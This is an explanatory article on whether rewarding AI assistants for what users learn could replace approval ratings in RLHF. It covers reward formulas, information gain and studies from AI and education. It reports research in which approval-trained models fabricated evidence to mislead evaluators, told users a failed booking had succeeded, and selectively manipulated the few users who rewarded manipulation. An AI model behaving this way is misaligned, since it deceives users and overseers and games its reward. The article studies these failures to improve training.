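# Rewarding AI assistants for what users learn instead of what users approve

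## Approval as a training signal and the proposal to replace it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that predicts text, which its developer has trained further to answer people's requests. Much of that further training uses rewards: the model writes an answer, some procedure scores it, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A large part of the score usually comes from approval, which is how much people like the answer, or how much a second model that imitates those people predicts they would like it. Developers can collect approval for almost every kind of request. But people can like an answer that taught them nothing or left them believing something false, and training on approval rewards those answers too.

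One alternative is to reward the assistant when its answer leaves the user less uncertain about the question, or leads the user to put more probability on the true answer. Researchers have built working versions for narrow tasks such as quiz questions and school mathematics. It is much harder to tell whether such a reward could replace approval in a general assistant.

### From a preference to a reward

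The standard way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI gave the method its now familiar form with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained a copy of the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. For each of about 33,000 requests, the contractors also ranked four to nine model answers. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

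The prediction rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. A high score means only that the labelers would probably have picked that answer over its rivals.

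Reinforcement learning then raises the score. InstructGPT answered about 31,000 further requests that carried no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the quantity to maximise was, in its basic form,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the answer now and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the probability before this stage began. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and $\beta$ sets its strength. OpenAI added it because the reward model is only an imitation of people. A model that pursues the score without limit ends up producing answers that the reward model overrates.

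The labelers who judged InstructGPT's answers had not asked most of the questions themselves, and OpenAI acknowledged in its paper that they could misread what the user wanted. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When the criteria for a good answer conflicted, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and told labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The procedure never checked what a reader knew after reading an answer.

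Experiments in this field mostly use one of three training algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, makes several updates from one batch of answers and, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, removes any benefit from changing an answer's probability by more than a set factor, such as 20%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs without a reward model, which makes it much easier to run, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same request and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. PPO and GRPO can train a model to increase any score that a developer can compute for an answer, so a developer who wants to replace approval can change the score and keep the rest of the algorithm.

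Approval is also only one part of current training. The RLHF Book describes it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar mix for ChatGPT, whose reward signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules, and whether users like them. So the realistic target for replacement is the part of the reward that depends on whether people like the answers.

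### Measuring what an answer tells someone

To pay for information, a developer needs a unit for it. Take a question with several possible answers. A user's belief is the set of probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ that the user assigns to them, and the entropy of the belief measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when the user is sure. It is 1 bit for an even split between two possibilities and 2 bits for an even split among four. The information gain from a message is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Since nobody knows in advance which message will arrive, the useful planning quantity is the average over the possible messages $m$, the expected information gain (EIG):

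$$\text{EIG} = \sum_m P(m)\,\big[H(p) - H(p \mid m)\big]$$

Here $p \mid m$ is the belief after message $m$. Statisticians use the same expression to choose experiments, with the experiment's result in place of the message. *CO-BED* (2023), a paper on that subject, notes that this expression equals the mutual information between the result and the unknown quantity, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other.

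Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that two medicines interact and that they don't, and asks a source that is right 90% of the time. If the source answers "yes", the user should move to 90% for an interaction. If it answers "no", the user should move to 90% against. The entropy afterwards is the same in both cases:

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

The user started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.53 bits. A perfect source would have provided the full bit, and a source that answered by coin flip would have provided nothing.

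A user who already thinks an interaction is 90% likely gains less from the same source, 0.21 bits on average. By the user's own estimate, there is an 82% chance that the source agrees, which raises the user's confidence to about 99% and lowers entropy by 0.37 bits. There is an 18% chance that it disagrees, which reduces the user's confidence to 50% and raises entropy by 0.53 bits. An assistant rewarded for the fall in entropy after each message would therefore lose reward for contradicting this user, even when the user was wrong.

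A different formula gives the same average. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) lists several equivalent ways to write expected information gain. One is the expected KL divergence between the belief before and the belief after, which roughly measures how far the belief has moved. In the example, the divergence is 0.10 bits when the source agrees and 0.74 bits when it disagrees, which again averages to 0.21. An experimenter choosing between studies can use either formula, because the choice comes before the result, but the difference matters to a developer who rewards each message. The entropy formula rewards the assistant when the user becomes more certain, and the KL formula when the user's belief moves, so either can reward the assistant when the user comes to believe something false.

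### Paying for the change in belief

The proposal is to estimate the user's belief before and after the answer and reward the assistant for the change, regardless of how the user would have rated the answer. A warm, well-organised answer about the medicines gets no reward if it leaves the user at 50/50, while a curt one gets a large reward if it takes the user most of the way to the truth.

The mathematics behind the proposal dates from Lindley (1956), *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, which used the entropy Claude Shannon had devised for communication to compare experiments, given what the experimenter believed beforehand. The measure was meant for cases where the aim is to learn about the world rather than to make a particular decision. Bernardo did not justify it in terms of decisions until 1979, according to *Optimal experimental design* (2024). Lindley's setting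 was also much easier than an assistant's, because the experimenter who chose the study was the person who learned from it and could write down the starting belief. An assistant chooses messages for somebody else, cannot see that person's beliefs, and under this proposal is rewarded for changing them.

The proposal's other root is in education, where schools have long judged teaching by what pupils can do in a test afterwards. The tutoring system in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) similarly bases its reward on whether a student goes on to correctly answer the question they had got wrong, combined with their performance over the whole practice session. A test result is a cruder measure than a belief, but it is much easier to observe.

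Recent work also uses "information gain" to mean what the assistant learns from the user. *InfoPO* (2026), for example, rewards an agent when a user's reply changes what the agent does next. This is a separate goal from helping users learn, and an assistant could become very good at it without teaching them anything.

### What the case for replacement needs

The argument for putting information gain in approval's place has five premises.

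1. Approval departs from information. If people reliably preferred the answers that informed them best, their ratings would already do the job. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things that are easy to run together: whether an answer is correct, whether a person judges it correct, and what the training reward predicts that person will judge. In their experiments, training on the prediction raised human approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points and barely improved correctness. More recently Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people were less satisfied with a chatbot under instructions to put accuracy first than with the same model at its defaults, although the accuracy-first version did much better at keeping to the truth under pressure.

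2. Information gain can be defined so that only true information pays. The entropy formula fails this test, because a user who is sure of a falsehood has zero entropy. Nor does the failure need a foolish user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a chatbot that picks its examples to fit what the user already suspects. A user who takes those examples for a fair sample, and reasons from them perfectly, grows more confident without getting any nearer to the truth. A better definition has to bring the truth in, for instance by paying for the rise in the logarithm of the probability that the user gives to the true answer. Somebody then has to know the true answer.

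3. It can be measured. A rating takes one click. A belief has no button, most people don't carry explicit probabilities around, and few would put up with a quiz before and after every reply. Developers can let a language model play the user, but then the reward depends on how closely that model resembles a person.

4. It survives optimisation. Approval was a sensible measure of quality until models began to train against it, and information gain could go the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) trains a model to write explanations and rewards it for raising the probability that a student model gives to the correct solution. The paper warns that an explanation could score well by simply repeating the solution, from which the student would learn nothing it could use on another problem. Its remedy is a second reward term, which checks that each step of the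 explanation makes sense given what the student already understands.

5. It covers what users want. Someone who asks for a birthday poem is not trying to resolve an uncertainty. In the requests that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 46% asked for a piece of text and 11% for brainstorming, while question answering of all kinds made up 15%. Those figures come from developers trying out an early system, and habits have surely changed since, but the share of requests with no fact at stake is unlikely to have fallen to nothing.

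The argument can fail in part and still support a narrower proposal. If people don't want information from every request, a developer could reward information gain on factual questions and keep approval for poems, which would fit the mixture of signals that OpenAI already describes. Problems with defining information gain, measuring it or protecting it from gaming are more serious, because the reward would then fail on the questions it was designed for. The gap between approval and information, however wide, is a reason to be dissatisfied with approval but not enough to justify replacing it, since a developer could instead collect better ratings from better-informed raters.

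A few existing systems come close to the proposal. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) rewards a model by the log probability that a reader assigns to the true answer after reading the model's text. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) rewards a tutor called EDUARDO for how much better a student does on a new variant of the problem after the lesson. In both cases a language model plays the reader or student during training. The system in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* learns from real students, but it chooses which help to show them, which is a far smaller task than writing the answers.

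## How far approval departs from what people learn

To test whether approval departs from learning, researchers have to measure both how much people approved of some material and what they knew after seeing it. Universities have collected both kinds of data for decades through student ratings of teachers and exams. The evidence on AI assistants is newer and more limited, and some of the most direct comes from an experiment on approval training.

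### Answers that evaluators could not check

Wen and colleagues ran that experiment in 2024 on models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Those models are now small and dated, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current systems. The design is still worth knowing in detail because every question had an answer key.

In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question and two possible answers, then picked one answer and argued for it. An evaluator who could consult the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Few people can read that much in three minutes, so the evaluators had to search for the relevant lines or rely on the model's argument. In the programming task, a model wrote a program for a difficult exercise. The evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked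 and could run it on inputs they chose.

The team recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, for the reading task and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programming task. It paid them more for correct judgements. For each task, the evaluators judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after approval training, without knowing which version had written each answer.

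Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was trained to imitate people who had judged such answers and arguments without a time limit. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how evaluators tested programs. Evaluators in a pilot had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program received a reward of 1 if it passed its two simplest tests in the dataset, and 0 otherwise.

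As approval rose without a matching gain in correctness, the evaluators' own judgements got worse:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted as correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
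| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

The error rate matters most for the premise because it comes close to measuring what readers believed after reading. Evaluators who read arguments from the model trained on the task-specific reward were wrong 58.5% of the time, even though they had the passage in front of them. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given an error rate of 50%.

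The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the higher error rate. The rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain it either.

Training changed the answers themselves. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical before, and evaluators found it convincing afterwards. The untrained version also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the error easy to notice. Training removed many of these warning signs without correcting the errors. After training, incorrect programs were also harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator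 wrote.

The task-specific reward imitated judges who had no time limit, yet training on it produced the largest rise in error rate. This result is relevant to the rival idea of using better-informed raters, though perhaps the reward model imitated those judges poorly. When Wen and colleagues trained on the answer key instead, correctness improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

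The experiment compares two versions of a model, so it can't show how much an evaluator would have known without reading an answer from either. "Approval" here means judging an answer correct, which is narrower than liking it.

### Ratings from users who can be misled

Those evaluators wanted the right answer and had a financial reason to look for it. Ordinary users have no financial reason to do so, and they often rate an answer before they can know whether it was good.

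*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) trained models on this kind of rating, using other language models as simulated users. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave acceptably. It was trained further over several rounds on its own best- and worst-rated conversations.

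In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking software returned an error they could not see. After training, the assistant told them that the booking had succeeded. A user who believes this gives a thumbs-up, but would rate the answer differently after arriving at the restaurant, so some researchers simulate an answer's consequences before asking for the rating. In the other three settings, users talked about problems such as addiction, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or raised political topics. Training made the assistant more likely to encourage the harmful choice, or to agree strongly with whatever opinion the question implied.

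The researchers also tried a population in which only 2% of users would reward manipulation. The model learned to identify these users from cues in the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of the conversations would have seen mostly sensible advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no increase in either.

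Two obvious fixes worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the bad behavior, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to judge and filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

All of this evidence comes from simulated users. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings don't represent real ones in every setting, and argue only that a small minority of real people probably rate this way. If they are right, approval could match what users learn for 98 users in 100, and so look like an excellent measure on average, while a model trained on approval could still mislead the other two.

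### Thumbs ratings in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how real users rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, took more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a language model to identify conversations that could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. For each of these groups, they compared the share of thumbs-up with the share across all rated interactions.

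Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. In the rarer cases where the harm seemed to have already happened, the share was again above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below it when they appeared to have acted against their values or taken on a judgement that was not their own.

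Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to regret. A user who sends a message that Claude drafted and then sees it damage a relationship knows that something went wrong, but a user who comes to believe in a conspiracy usually doesn't. Most users in the false-belief group kept their false beliefs. If this explanation is right, users' ratings can penalise only the errors they notice, which by definition exclude successful deceptions.

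There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a user may have liked something other than the false claim. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. The team acknowledges all three problems.

Another problem is that the classifier identified adopted beliefs from what users wrote, and the typical signs included thanking Claude or telling it "you've opened my eyes". People who write such things will tend to click thumbs-up, which biases approval upward in these cases. The cases of regretted action have the opposite bias, since the classifier often recognised them by the regret. There was also no answer key, so which beliefs counted as false depended on a language model's judgement.

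The harm also looks rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. Even at that rate, a popular assistant would expose many people to this risk.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model would push an assistant in this direction. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers of the three kinds, drew 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among them. The selected answers were harmful about as often as randomly picked ones, so this reward model was roughly neutral toward such answers. That is better than rewarding them, but it would not train an assistant to stop giving them.

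### Learning more and feeling it less

None of these studies tested whether people had learned something they could use on their own. The best evidence on that comes from classrooms. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard.

The experiment took up two class meetings in the twelfth week of each course. In one meeting, half the students attended a polished lecture in which the instructor explained the material and solved the example problems. The other half tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solutions. The two halves swapped methods at the next meeting, which covered a new topic. Both methods used the same handouts and slides. After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned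 and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The person who wrote the tests had seen a list of learning objectives but not the teaching materials.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. An average student from the active class would have outscored about 68% of the lecture students, while rating their own learning higher than only about 29% of them did.

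The cause seems to have been fluency, or how smoothly the material came across. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively felt that they had learned more, and once the analysis controlled for this, the type of class made no further difference to how much they felt they had learned. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 described the active class as disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. They took the struggle as a sign that they were learning badly. Deslauriers and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment with a five-minute video, in which viewers of a fluent lecturer expected to remember more than viewers of a halting one, but both groups remembered the same amount.

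This is a concern for approval training because an assistant's typical answer resembles the lecture in being fluent, complete and easy to follow. Users rating it straight afterwards would favor it over a reply that made them attempt the problem first. But the experiment covered one class per method at one selective university, with a test on the same day. Most of the students also had little experience of such intensive group work.

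Other classroom studies partly support this. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in lecture-based courses felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in courses with a lot of group activity. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to an active or a conventional statistics workshop. The 39 students who returned questionnaires showed more knowledge and confidence after the active version but did not rate it higher. In the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, however, medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions, on all four survey questions and on both days. The paper suggests that more advanced students may be better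 judges of their own learning, though the subject matter could also explain the difference.

The same mismatch may occur with AI. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, gave 212 of 318 university students access to a GPT model while they studied Python programming or game theory, then tested everyone without it. Some students used the model passively, copying its answers or leaving it alone. They did not score significantly better than students without AI, yet willingness to use AI in education rose most clearly among the passive users in the Python course. Active users, who tried problems first or checked the model's answers, did better on the exam, and their willingness barely changed. Students chose how to use the model, so the difference in scores may reflect differences between the students rather than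 how they used it. Willingness to use AI is also only a rough stand-in for approval of an answer, and passive users' worries about relying too much on AI grew more than active users' did.

### Do students learn more from teachers they rate highly?

A single experiment can show that what people approve of sometimes differs from what helps them learn, but estimating how often this happens requires larger collections of data. The largest concern student ratings of university teachers.

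Many universities teach one course in parallel sections, with different instructors but the same final exam. If students learn more from the teachers they rate highly, the sections with higher ratings should have higher exam averages. A much-cited 1981 review by Peter Cohen found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam averages, which would mean ratings account for about 18% of the variation in exam results between sections. Universities used this finding for decades to defend student ratings as a measure of teaching.

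In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) assembled 97 of these comparisons. The simple average correlation was 0.23. But most of the comparisons involved ten sections or fewer, and some of the small ones had correlations near 0.9, while the large ones showed little or no correlation. A study of six sections needs a very large correlation to reach statistical significance, and journals prefer significant results, so the small published studies probably exaggerated the link. After Uttl and colleagues corrected for this, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.12, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation. In the 34 comparisons that also adjusted for students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected estimates ranged from –0.06 to 0.08.

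Uttl and his co-authors conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated. If so, a developer who rewarded teachers for these ratings would be rewarding whatever else makes students give high ratings, not bad teaching. The Harvard study instead found that the class that taught more got lower ratings.

Most section studies are weakened by letting students choose their own sections, since keen students may end up with particular teachers. Carrell and West (2010) studied the US Air Force Academy in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* because it assigns students to professors at random. The published analysis covers 10,534 students, according to *Two Professors Try to Redefine Professor Quality* (2010) on the education blog Big Education Ape. The mathematician Keith Devlin explains why the exam results are unusually trustworthy in *Student Teaching Evaluations are Effective, but Not in the Way You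 Think*. All sections of a core course share a syllabus and an exam, and in mathematics each professor grades one question for every student, so a lenient grader can't inflate their own class's results. Students must then take more advanced courses that build on the first, again with randomly assigned professors.

Ratings predicted how well a professor's students performed in that professor's own course but were poor predictors of performance in the follow-on courses. According to the published abstract of *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, professors who were good at raising results in their own course taught in ways that improved their ratings but harmed their students' later achievement. In mathematics and science, students of more experienced professors tended to do worse in the first course and better afterwards. By Devlin's account, a professor one standard deviation above the average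 raised students' results in the course by 0.08 to 0.21 standard deviations.

This evidence supports the premise, because ratings failed to identify the teaching that produced lasting learning. But the exam at the end of the first course failed in the same way. A university that had replaced ratings with immediate test results would have rewarded many of the same professors and done the same damage. An assistant rewarded for what a user believes a minute after reading its answer could also go wrong this way, so the timing of the measurement matters at least as much as the choice between a rating and a test.

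### What ratings do pick up

Ratings can carry real information about correctness. In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, evaluators judged about 69% of programs correctly before approval training began, and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether a program passed the full set of tests. Approval lost much of this information once a model was trained to increase it. The section studies may also make ratings look weaker than they are, because they compare professional teachers of the same course, who probably differ much less from one another than a model's best answer differs from its worst. People whose ratings don't distinguish between two competent lecturers may easily tell a competent answer from a useless one.

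Ratings also cover things that a belief test leaves out. Students told Deslauriers and colleagues that effective teaching meant clear explanations, good organisation and smooth delivery. Those are merits in an answer, even when they are a poor guide to learning. Readers in an experiment finish a confusing answer because that is their task, but at home they may give up halfway and learn nothing. A test about a fixed question also can't detect that the user wanted to know something slightly different, or that the answer was accurate but cruel, whereas users can give a thumbs-down for any of these reasons.

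What people approve of can change, too. In a later physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of the semester explaining the evidence for active learning and warning students that a feeling of learning can mislead them. By the end, over 65% reported that their view of active learning's effectiveness had significantly improved, and 75% said the presentation had helped them feel more favorably about it. There was no comparison class, so some of the change may have come from students getting used to the method. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette, in *Lessons in learning*, that overall course evaluations went up in every Harvard course his group had moved to active learning. Approval and learning can evidently rise together once people understand what is helping them. To use this with an assistant, a developer would have to show users how much they had learned before asking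 for a rating, which would require measuring their learning anyway.

The gap between approval and information also depends on who gives the rating. In the Harvard experiment, students who already knew more physics judged more accurately how much they had learned. The same is probably true of an assistant's users. A programmer can often tell quickly that a suggested fix is wrong, while a patient asking about an unfamiliar drug has little to judge by except how the answer reads. People ask for information mostly when they lack it, so a developer who relies on their approval is often relying on the people least able to judge the answer.

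## Learning about the user and informing the user

A reward for information would not rely on users to judge the answer. But most published information-gain rewards measure how much the assistant learns about the user or the task, rather than how much the user learns about the world. Many of these systems work well, but their results don't show that a developer could replace approval with a reward for what users learn.

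### One conversation, two scores

Suppose that a solar and a lunar eclipse are both due this month, and a user asks whether it is safe to watch the eclipse without special glasses. The assistant considers both meanings equally likely, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty about the question. It asks which eclipse the user means, and the user says the lunar one. The assistant is now certain what the user wants to know, but the user still thinks it equally likely that watching a lunar eclipse without special glasses is safe or unsafe.

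The assistant then explains that a lunar eclipse is safe to watch because it is only a dimmer full moon. If the user becomes 95% sure of this, the user's entropy falls to 0.29 bits. The assistant already knew the question and the facts, so it learned nothing by writing the explanation.

| Point in the conversation | Assistant's uncertainty about the user's meaning | User's uncertainty about safety |
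|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| After the clarifying question and reply | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| After the explanation | 0 bits | 0.29 bits |

A reward for the assistant's learning would credit only the question, while a reward for the user's learning would credit only the explanation. In real conversations the two overlap. The user might infer from the question that the type of eclipse matters, and the assistant would learn something about the user from a puzzled reply to the explanation. Still, either kind of learning can happen without the other. A market researcher learns a lot about people without teaching them anything, and readers learn from an encyclopedia that contains no information about them.

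An assistant can also be uncertain about the world. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, sorted 19,022 events from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by what the missing information was about. It was about things like the state of a booking or the company's rules in 89.1% of cases, and about what the customer wanted in the other 10.9%. Their system, PROUR, rewards useful questions of both kinds. But when an assistant looks up a ticket number to complete a task, it reduces its own uncertainty, and the customer may never see the number.

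### Replies that change what the assistant does

*InfoPO* trains agents to collect missing details before they act on a request such as booking a flight for next week. After each reply from the user, the training software takes the next action that the agent actually wrote and calculates its probability twice, once with the reply in view and once with the words "No information found" in its place. The reward for the turn is the average difference over the $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ of that action:

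$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation before the reply, $o_t$ is the reply, $\varnothing$ is the placeholder and $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training. Suppose the user says they are leaving from Leeds, and the agent writes a flight search ten tokens long. If the model gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.9 with the reply and 0.1 without it, that token contributes $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If the reply makes no difference to the other nine tokens, the turn earns $2.2/10 = 0.22$. If the user had replied only "thanks", the turn would usually earn close to nothing.

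In an idealised version of the formula, the expected reward equals the mutual information between the user's reply and the agent's next action. The paper proves that an agent needs a minimum amount of this information to succeed. If a user has one of $M$ equally likely intentions and the agent may get it wrong with probability at most $\delta$, the expected total must be at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M-1)$$

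where $h(\delta)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\delta$. For eight intentions and a 10% error rate, the minimum is about 2.25 bits. But an agent can collect that much and still fail, because the formula rewards any change in its behavior, including one that results from misreading the reply.

*InfoPO* therefore combines this reward with one for completing the task. It uses GRPO, which learns nothing when all the attempts in a group get the same score. Early in training this happened in 31% to 81% of groups, depending on the model and the benchmark. The combined learning signal for an attempt is

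$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{1+e^{s/T}}\,A_{\text{info}}$$

Each $A$ on the right is a reward measured relative to the group's average, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's task scores, and $\beta$ and $T$ are constants. When every attempt gets the same task score, the information reward has a weight of $\beta/2$. As the scores spread out, this weight falls toward zero.

The paper reports relative gains of 14% to 16% over other GRPO-based methods. The gains are in an average of 13 scores on tasks that include travel planning, programming and customer service, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average was 0.455, up from 0.395 with a method called UserRL. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.416 to 0.481. The larger model's gain over RAGEN, its strongest competitor, was smaller, at 11%.

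The result most relevant to replacing approval is from training on the information reward alone, which raised the larger model's average from 0.267 to 0.312 but lowered the smaller model's from 0.326 to 0.319. Learning about the user therefore helped a lot alongside a task reward but was a poor objective by itself.

### Checking against the right answer

*InfoPO*'s information reward doesn't measure whether a reply brought the agent closer to what the user wanted. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added this measure in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained a small model to write clarifying questions for a customer-service agent, and rewarded it for the rise in the log probability it gave to a written statement of the customer's true goal.

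They also trained a version on another language model's rating of each question's quality, which is much closer to an approval reward. The agent completed 15.4% of tasks with no clarifying questions, 13.2% with the version trained on ratings and 17.8% with the version trained on information gain. The information-gain version also asked fewer questions, 1.3 per task against 2.9. Both versions did equally well on retail tasks like those in training, so the whole difference in completion rate came from airline tasks, where the agent completed 17.3% with the information-gain version and 8.0% with the ratings version. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the gap is about five tasks.

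Deng and colleagues had the simulated customer give details only when a question was specific and relevant. If it had revealed its goal in response to any question, however vague, the model could have earned the reward without learning to ask good questions. Real customers often volunteer details, so training on their replies could bring this problem back.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, object that *InfoPO* calculates its reward with the same model it is training, so the measure shifts as the model changes. Their system, CIGAsk, instead uses a frozen model to measure how much the user's reply raises the log probability of the known correct answer. A second reward adds 0.3 when the assistant asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one.

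On questions about financial tables, the 7-billion-parameter version of CIGAsk asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.581 for a model that was trained only to imitate examples and never asked. But only about 16% of the requests in that dataset are ambiguous. If the test had the same mix, around 60% of the requests CIGAsk asked about were already clear.

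CIGAsk's formula is the accuracy gain, applied to a frozen model's belief after it reads what the user wrote. If the frozen model instead played the user and read what the assistant wrote, the same calculation would estimate how well the assistant had informed a user. So the proposal could reuse some of CIGAsk's method, even though CIGAsk's results don't apply to it.

### Becoming surer about what to recommend

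A film recommender often has no correct answer to check against. In *Ask to Be Sure*, Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026) instead reward it for becoming more certain. They have the model produce five lists of five films from the conversation so far, then count how often each film appears, giving more weight to higher positions. They measure uncertainty as the entropy $H$ of the films' shares of this weighted count. Without the weights, $H$ would be 4.6 bits if all 25 films were different and 2.3 bits if every list contained the same five films.

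They score an assistant's message either by the fall in entropy once the user has replied or by the fall by the end of the conversation:

$$I_{\text{turn}} = H(C_1) - H(C_2) \qquad I_{\text{conversation}} = H(C_1) - H(C_{\text{end}})$$

$C_1$ is the conversation before the message, $C_2$ adds the message and the user's reply, and $C_{\text{end}}$ is the finished conversation. The second score can credit a question whose benefit comes later, but it also credits the question with whatever later messages achieved.

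The team used these scores to pick the better of two candidate messages, then used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model on the choices. They compared this model with one trained on CollabLLM, an earlier reward that combines whether the assistant found the right film with another model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. INSPIRED and ReDial are collections of conversations about films.

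| Training | Found the right film, INSPIRED | Found the right film, ReDial | Average turns needed, ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 25.4% | 2.94 |
| CollabLLM reward | 26.6% | 30.0% | 2.86 |
| Fall in entropy per turn | 27.9% | 31.6% | 2.75 |
| Fall in entropy per conversation | 27.0% | 32.8% | 2.74 |

The advantage over CollabLLM is clear on ReDial, but on INSPIRED it is about as large as the variation between runs. Computing the entropy reward doesn't require knowing the right film, but the procedure that generated the training conversations used it, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would work without that information at any stage. A language model played the user throughout, and no people judged the results.

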